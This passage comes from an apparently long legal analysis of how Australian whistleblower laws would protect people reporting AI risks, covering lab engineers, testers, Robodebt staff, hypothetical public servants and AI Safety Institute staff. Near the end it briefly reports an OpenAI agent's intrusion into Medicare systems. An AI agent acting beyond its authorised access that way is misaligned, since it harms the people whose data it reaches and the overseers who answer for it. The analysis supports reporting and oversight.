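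If she thinks an attack is close and wants to call a journalist, she must go to ASIC or APRA first, even in an emergency, and the danger must be imminent. A model that has been on sale for six months without causing an attack would be hard to describe as an imminent danger. She would have a better argument if the lab planned to publish the model's weights on Friday, because anyone could then run the model and the lab could not recall it. Even then, a court could decide that an imminent release did not make the danger imminent.

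### Evaluators and unpaid testers

AI companies also rely on outsiders to test their models. Suppose an employee of a Melbourne testing firm under contract to an AI lab finds that a new model can break into the software that controls water-treatment plants. She is an eligible whistleblower because the Act covers the employees of suppliers. If she reports the finding to one of the lab's directors, she has also chosen a recipient the Act recognises.

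Her difficulty is that the lab may have done nothing wrong. It hired her to look for dangerous capabilities, and she found one before the model's release, which is how testing should work. Her report does not yet suggest misconduct or a danger created by the lab's conduct. A report would be much stronger if the lab released the model without fixing the problem, so she should report again then rather than rely on her original findings.

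The lab might respond by cancelling the testing firm's contract. The Act bans harming one person because of another's report, and a company is normally a "person" in law, so the firm could arguably claim compensation as well as the evaluator. This would matter in a small industry where a handful of labs provide most of the work.

An unpaid tester also has to show that he supplies the lab with a service. If the lab invited him to test the model before release, he can argue that his testing is an unpaid service, like the skating volunteer's in *Greaves*. The corporate regime does not protect a member of the public who discovers the same capability while using the lab's chatbot, because he is a customer.

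Public reward programmes fall between the two. A tester must already be eligible when he reports, and it is unclear whether submitting a first finding counts as the service that makes him eligible. His case would be stronger with a second finding. Both testers must also avoid the address most labs advertise for such reports, unless the company has authorised the people who read it to receive whistleblower disclosures.

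### Australian law and the AIWI guide

Ganz and Koch wrote their July 2026 guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier AI companies. Its main audience is American lawmakers. They argue that ordinary whistleblower laws suit AI badly because many protect only reports of lawbreaking, and many of the new risks fall under no law. They cite research from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of frauds and internal audits exposed 16.5%. Fraud investigators know what they are looking for, so these figures do not show how well whistleblowers would detect a dangerous model.

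| Ganz and Koch's recommendation | The corporate regime |
|---|---|
| Protect reports of dangers to the public, whatever the cause | The wording does this, but no court has applied it to AI |
| Protect reports of any breach of state or federal law | Expressly protects only reports about listed financial laws and serious federal offences |
| Cover evaluators, contractors, former employees and job applicants | Covers all of these except job applicants |
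| Let employees report to their own manager | Only if the manager is senior or the company has authorised them |
| Let employees report to relevant regulators, the police and legislators | Only ASIC and APRA, with members of parliament as a last resort |
| Require the employee to prove a link between report and retaliation, and the employer to rebut it with "clear and convincing" evidence | Easier for both: the employee needs only some evidence of harm, and the employer must disprove the claim on the balance of probabilities |
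| Set fines as a share of revenue | Civil penalties can reach 10% of annual turnover, up to a cap |
| Expressly compensate people for lost shares and options | Does not mention them, but sets no cap on compensation |
| Let foreign workers stay in the country while they bring a claim | No such right |
| Give the agency that receives reports AI expertise and deadlines for replying | ASIC is not a specialist in AI, and the Act sets no deadline |

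Australian law already protects some reports about dangers that break no law. It also allows some disclosures to the press, which Ganz and Koch's guide does not recommend for the United States because they would be unprecedented there. The main weaknesses of Australian law concern who can receive a report and what happens after it is made.

The guide also recommends protecting people who raise risks as part of their normal work, as safety researchers and testers do. The corporate regime does not exclude such reports, but a manager accused of retaliation can say, as the chief executive did in *Reiche*, that the employee seemed to be just doing his job. A safety researcher with an alarming finding is therefore safer reporting it separately from routine memos and calling it a whistleblower report.

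Lost shares matter because they make up much of the pay at AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about US$557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. On those figures, dismissal could cost an engineer roughly US$245,000 to US$317,000 a year in shares alone. The Australian Act could compensate for that loss because it covers financial loss of any kind. It offers much less to an engineer on a work visa, who may have to leave the country before the case reaches court. Reiche, whose visa was also at risk, got an early trial but no right to stay.

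Ganz and Koch want every AI company to provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported. A foreign lab's Sydney subsidiary with 30 employees could easily be too small for Australian law to require even a whistleblower policy, although its parent is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The parent may have its own policy, but one written for California may not tell Australian employees whom they can report to and still be protected under Australian law.

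### An AI law or a better general law?

The best argument for AI-specific protection is that it could go into the AI bill the government expects to introduce in 2027, whereas the government has set no date for changing the corporate whistleblower law. A special law could name the new regulator as a recipient, expressly cover unpaid testers and protect reports about capabilities that no existing law prohibits. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would also work with the AI Safety Institute. Reports could therefore quickly reach people who understand them.

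The review of the OpenAI incident may have started this process, but probably not for employees. Its fourth recommendation asks the government to explore protections for disclosures by "AI developers and others", comparable to the existing "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict how government agencies can use information that organisations give them about cyber incidents. They encourage companies to admit their own problems, but do little for an employee whose company wants to keep quiet. The word "others" could cover employees, and the government should include them. An opinion article in Independent Australia argues that employees often notice the first signs of an AI failure but stay silent when managers treat errors as personal incompetence.

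The main argument against a separate law is that Australia already has too many whistleblower laws. An employee would have to decide whether her concern was about AI before she knew which rules applied. If the new law covered only frontier companies, it would protect someone who reported a dangerous new model but not a nurse at a private hospital who reported that an older, simpler program was causing stroke patients to be sent home. Many AI harms will come from ordinary companies that use the technology badly, and their employees may not think of themselves as AI workers. In their briefing, Reset.Tech Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre support adding protections to AI legislation but warn that these must match the protections in the Corporations Act to avoid fragmenting the law.

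Amending the general law would help the nurse as well as the engineer, but it could also narrow the law's protection. Almost 69% of the clients Mallesons surveyed found the threshold for misconduct or an improper state of affairs unclear, and the firm expects any reform to include clearer definitions. If Parliament clarified the phrase by limiting it to matters that concern ASIC and APRA, companies would find the law easier to apply, but employees of AI companies would lose one of their best arguments that the law covers them.

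Parliament would do better to keep one set of protections in the Corporations Act and use the AI bill to bring the new regulator into that scheme. The bill could make the regulator an eligible recipient and add breaches of the new duties to the list of disclosable matters. Parliament could also state that a danger to the public need not be imminent, illegal or within any regulator's responsibilities to be disclosable. The engineer in Sydney would then have a clear right to report her test results to a body that could understand them, under the same rules on retaliation and secrecy as other whistleblowers.

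The government could make part of this change by regulation, without waiting for the bill. It could add the privacy, online safety, communications and competition regulators to the list of recipients. The 2024 briefing called this a "low-hanging opportunity". Those agencies would need staff who can handle confidential reports, but they already receive complaints about the same companies.

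## Reporting AI risks from inside government

A public servant who reports a harmful AI system is more likely to be protected than a company employee, especially if the system breaks no law. The PID Act's list of disclosable conduct includes maladministration and unreasonable danger to health or safety. The Act also covers contractors' staff, who often build or run the government's software.

No court appears to have applied the PID Act to an AI system. The nearest real test is Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that the federal government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Robodebt relied on automated income averaging, which is simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Because staff could find the error with a calculator, the scheme is a much better guide to what happens to staff warnings than to whether staff would notice a fault hidden inside a model.

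### What staff and lawyers warned about Robodebt

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. Suppose a casual worker earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging spread the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the worker seemed to have hidden $1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits. According to The Canberra Times, the government left people to prove their debts were wrong, which could take enormous effort.

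The scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, and reports linked it to several suicides. The New Daily (2024) reports that the government agreed in 2020 to pay $1.8 billion to settle a class action.

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that averaging was "patently unreliable" when officials had no other evidence. The commission found that a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation.

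The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes several later warnings. In January 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the same department, emailed her concerns about the "smoothing process". Another official drafted an email stating that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation", but a later version was milder. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, told her supervisor and a help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She wrote that they were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

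Her colleague Jeannie-Marie Blake says she also objected, in mid-2016. According to HR Leader, she alleges that her team leader told her she could continue the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. Taylor took her concerns to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017 and retired that July. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but the department left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

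### Why the PID Act did not stop it

The PID Act was in force throughout but seems to have played no part. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *If the RoboDebt Internal Whistleblower Had Gone Public* notes that Taylor apparently did not go to the press or to an outside body such as the Ombudsman. There is no sign that anyone in her department treated her warnings as disclosures under the Act. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. A summary by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations lists automated decisions, government lawyers and the public service among their subjects, but not whistleblower protection.

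Taylor's message to her supervisor probably should have started the Act's procedure, because a supervisor must pass an allegation of fraud to an authorised officer. That duty is of little use if supervisors mistake such a warning for a complaint about workload or a question about procedure.

A formal investigation might not have stopped the scheme either, because under the Act Taylor's own department would normally have conducted it. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. The public service commissioner later examined the conduct of 16 people, according to the Australian Public Service Commission (2024). The inquiry found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints. It also found 13 breaches by her successor, Renée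 Leon, and breaches by ten other officials, SBS reports.

Under the present Act, the lawyers' advice would not have counted as a protected report, because giving legal advice is one of their ordinary functions. A lawyer whose advice is not acted on would have to make a separate report, alleging that officials were running an unlawful scheme after being warned.

The department could also have argued that Robodebt was government policy. That argument should have failed, because the exclusion covers conduct that relates only to a policy the official disagrees with. Ministers can decide to recover more overpayments, but that does not authorise officials to claim debts that people did not owe. Still, a supervisor in 2016 knew that ministers had approved the scheme, and could easily have concluded that a junior officer should not question it.

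If nobody allocated Taylor's warnings for investigation, she had no missed deadline to justify going to a journalist and could have faced prosecution for doing so. Moss identified this gap in 2016, while the scheme was running.

### A model that wrongly rejects claims

Suppose a department uses a machine-learning model to decide claims for disability payments. An officer who handles appeals rechecks 200 rejected claims and finds that 46 of the claimants qualified. Her manager replies that the model is more consistent than staff and tells her to stop checking.

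People with good claims are more likely to appeal, so the 46 cases do not show that 23% of all rejections are wrong. The officer should explain in her report how she chose the cases, but the Act does not require her to know the overall error rate or how the model works.

The Act covers the conduct of agencies, officials and contractors, so a model cannot commit maladministration. This should rarely matter in welfare cases, because social security law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the secretary. The manager's order to stop checking is even easier to report, because a person has chosen to ignore evidence of harm.

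Small changes in the facts would change the answer:

| What the officer reports | Is it disclosable? |
|---|---|
| The model rejects people who qualify, and managers know but do nothing | Yes, as maladministration and probably a breach of law |
| People with serious illnesses lose money they need for medicine because managers ignored the errors | Yes, also as a danger to health |
| Parliament has tightened the rules, and the model applies them correctly | No, if she simply disagrees with the new rules |
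| The minister chose to use AI, and she thinks people should make these decisions | No, because this is disagreement with policy |
| Officials gave the minister false accuracy figures before that choice | Yes, because the officials' conduct is separate from the policy |
| The model makes fewer mistakes than staff did, and the department corrects them quickly | Probably not |

The contents list on the Federal Register of Legislation indicates that the Act's protections apply despite other Commonwealth laws, so the officer can include relevant details from claimants' files in an internal report. But copying the files beforehand could still be a crime after *Boyle*, so she would do better to list the claim numbers instead.

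She could report to her supervisor, but her manager has already dismissed the problem, so she has a good reason to go to the Ombudsman, who can investigate or send the case back to the department. Bendall notes that maladministration remains among the most common subjects of reports, and defends leaving most investigations to agencies because their senior managers can fix problems. That makes sense for a faulty model if senior managers did not know about the fault, since they can switch the model off the same day, but much less sense if they have told the minister that it works.

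Funding is another obstacle. Bendall says the Ombudsman's office has never received ongoing funding for its PID work, and that its 2022 investigation found weaknesses in agencies' record-keeping, reprisal risk assessments and investigation reports. An investigator would need to test this model on a fair sample of claims, which takes time and technical skill. A department that lacks either could skip the test, ask the manager whether the model works, and finish the investigation within 90 days.

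### A vendor that hides failed tests

Suppose a company sells a government department a system that picks out urgent calls to a veterans' mental health line. The contract requires the system to recognise at least 95% of callers at immediate risk of suicide. In the final test it recognises 81%, but the company reports 96% to the department.

The engineer who ran the test counts as a public official because she works on a federal contract. She can disclose the company's false report to the department or the Ombudsman because it concerns a breach of law in carrying out the contract and endangers callers.

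The corporate regime may also protect her if she tells ASIC or a director of the company. Deceiving the Commonwealth to get paid is a serious federal crime, so she would not have to rely on the uncertain meaning of "danger to the public". But the two laws recognise different recipients, so making a separate report under each would be safer than sending a single email to everyone.

If the company had honestly reported the 81% and the department had installed the system anyway, the engineer would have to report the department under the PID Act. Her case would then depend on how well staff had recognised callers at risk before the system replaced them. If they had recognised 90%, installing the system would be hard to defend. If they had recognised only 70%, the system might save lives despite missing its target, and the danger would not obviously be unreasonable.

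The law could also leave some workers in the supply chain unprotected. If the vendor had built its system on a general-purpose model from an AI lab, a lab employee who adapted the model for this contract might be covered as a subcontractor's employee. But a researcher who had trained the same model two years earlier, for customers worldwide, would struggle to show that the work was for the purposes of an Australian government contract.

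### Targeting and surveillance tools

Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to search for suspects among one million travellers, 100 of whom are genuine suspects. The tool recognises 99% of suspects and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will find 99 suspects and flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flagged traveller in 100 is a suspect.

An analyst who thinks this is too intrusive cannot report it under the PID Act if the agency is using the tool lawfully, as a source of leads for staff to check, because that would be the proper performance of the agency's functions. The analyst could report a colleague who lied to a judge or minister to get a warrant, saying that a flagged traveller was 99% likely to be a suspect. It is less clear whether the Act covers careless reliance on the tool where nobody has lied. The analyst could argue that an agency does not properly perform its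 functions when it ignores a known error, but the agency would reply that judging the quality of intelligence is part of its job.

The analyst can safely report such a matter only to the agency or the IGIS, even if an innocent person is about to be harmed.

An air force officer testing a targeting tool might find that it sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks, and that commanders plan to use it without a human check. The officer could report an unreasonable danger to safety and perhaps a breach of the laws of war. The "proper performance" exclusion would not normally apply, because the armed forces as a whole are not an intelligence agency. But a general objection to autonomous weapons would fall under the policy exclusion.

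The officer might still be unable to go public if Defence ignored the report. Targeting tools depend on satellite images and intercepted signals, much of which probably comes from intelligence agencies. The ban on revealing intelligence information applies whatever the officer's job is. The officer would also be wise to leave the test data at work, given what happened to McBride.

### Staff of the AI Safety Institute

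Australia's AI Safety Institute describes itself as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which advertised the job of general manager as a senior executive post in the public service. The Institute's employees are therefore public officials and belong to the department for the purposes of the PID Act, even though the Institute has no statute of its own.

The Institute tests and analyses new models, advises regulators, takes part in joint tests with other countries, and collaborates with frontier labs under memorandums of understanding. The assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, described it in July as "a national testing capability" (Weatherall 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The Institute's staff may therefore learn of dangers that the public and other regulators don't know about.

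Suppose an Institute tester examines the Sydney engineer's model and also finds that it gives useful help towards a poison-gas attack in 12 of 40 trials. The lab says it will release the model anyway. The tester is a public official, but the lab's decision is not disclosable conduct, because the lab is neither a federal agency nor, in this example, a government contractor. A memorandum of understanding does not normally make a company a contractor. If the lab also sold a chatbot to a department, the tester could report wrongdoing connected with that sale, but not everything else the lab did.

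The tester has only a weak argument for protection under the corporate regime, which is that they are a supplier's employee because the Commonwealth supplies the lab with free testing. But the Institute tests models for the government's benefit, so a court may well decide that the lab is the subject of the work rather than its customer.

The tester can report dangerous capabilities to a manager, because the tester's job is to find them. The manager and the department can then decide whether to alert ministers, the police or a regulator. This would be adequate if everyone did their job. A tester who instead emailed the results to a journalist could lose their job and any protection.

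The PID Act becomes useful if the manager hides the result. For example, the manager might remove the 12 successful trials from the Institute's advice because the lab has threatened to end its cooperation. That could be maladministration or misconduct in scientific advice, and the tester could report it to an authorised officer elsewhere in the department or to the Ombudsman. If the minister received the full advice and chose to do nothing, the tester would have no grounds for a report under the Act, however dangerous the model was.

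The tester might be unable to take the matter outside government even if the investigation was inadequate. The Institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and the Act bars external disclosure of anything that came from the Directorate. A tester who might later need to show that a model is dangerous would benefit from keeping the Institute's own results separate from the Directorate's.

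The OpenAI incident illustrates the division between the two laws. The company knew of its agent's intrusion for about four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs, and the Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email was sent. An Institute employee could have used the PID Act to report serious negligence by officials in handling the email, though a delay of a day and a half is probably not enough. The Act would not have covered a report about OpenAI's own delay in notifying the government.

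This difference will matter more if labs have to tell the government about dangerous behaviour by their models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations from the review of the incident, including one to consider such a duty. Under such a duty, officials at the planned regulator would hold many more of the labs' secrets. Parliament could let them and the Institute's staff make protected reports about a private lab to a short list of other agencies, such as the police. Labs might object that this would make them less willing to cooperate, but the objection would be weak if the law already required them to hand over the information and the receiving agencies had to keep it secret.
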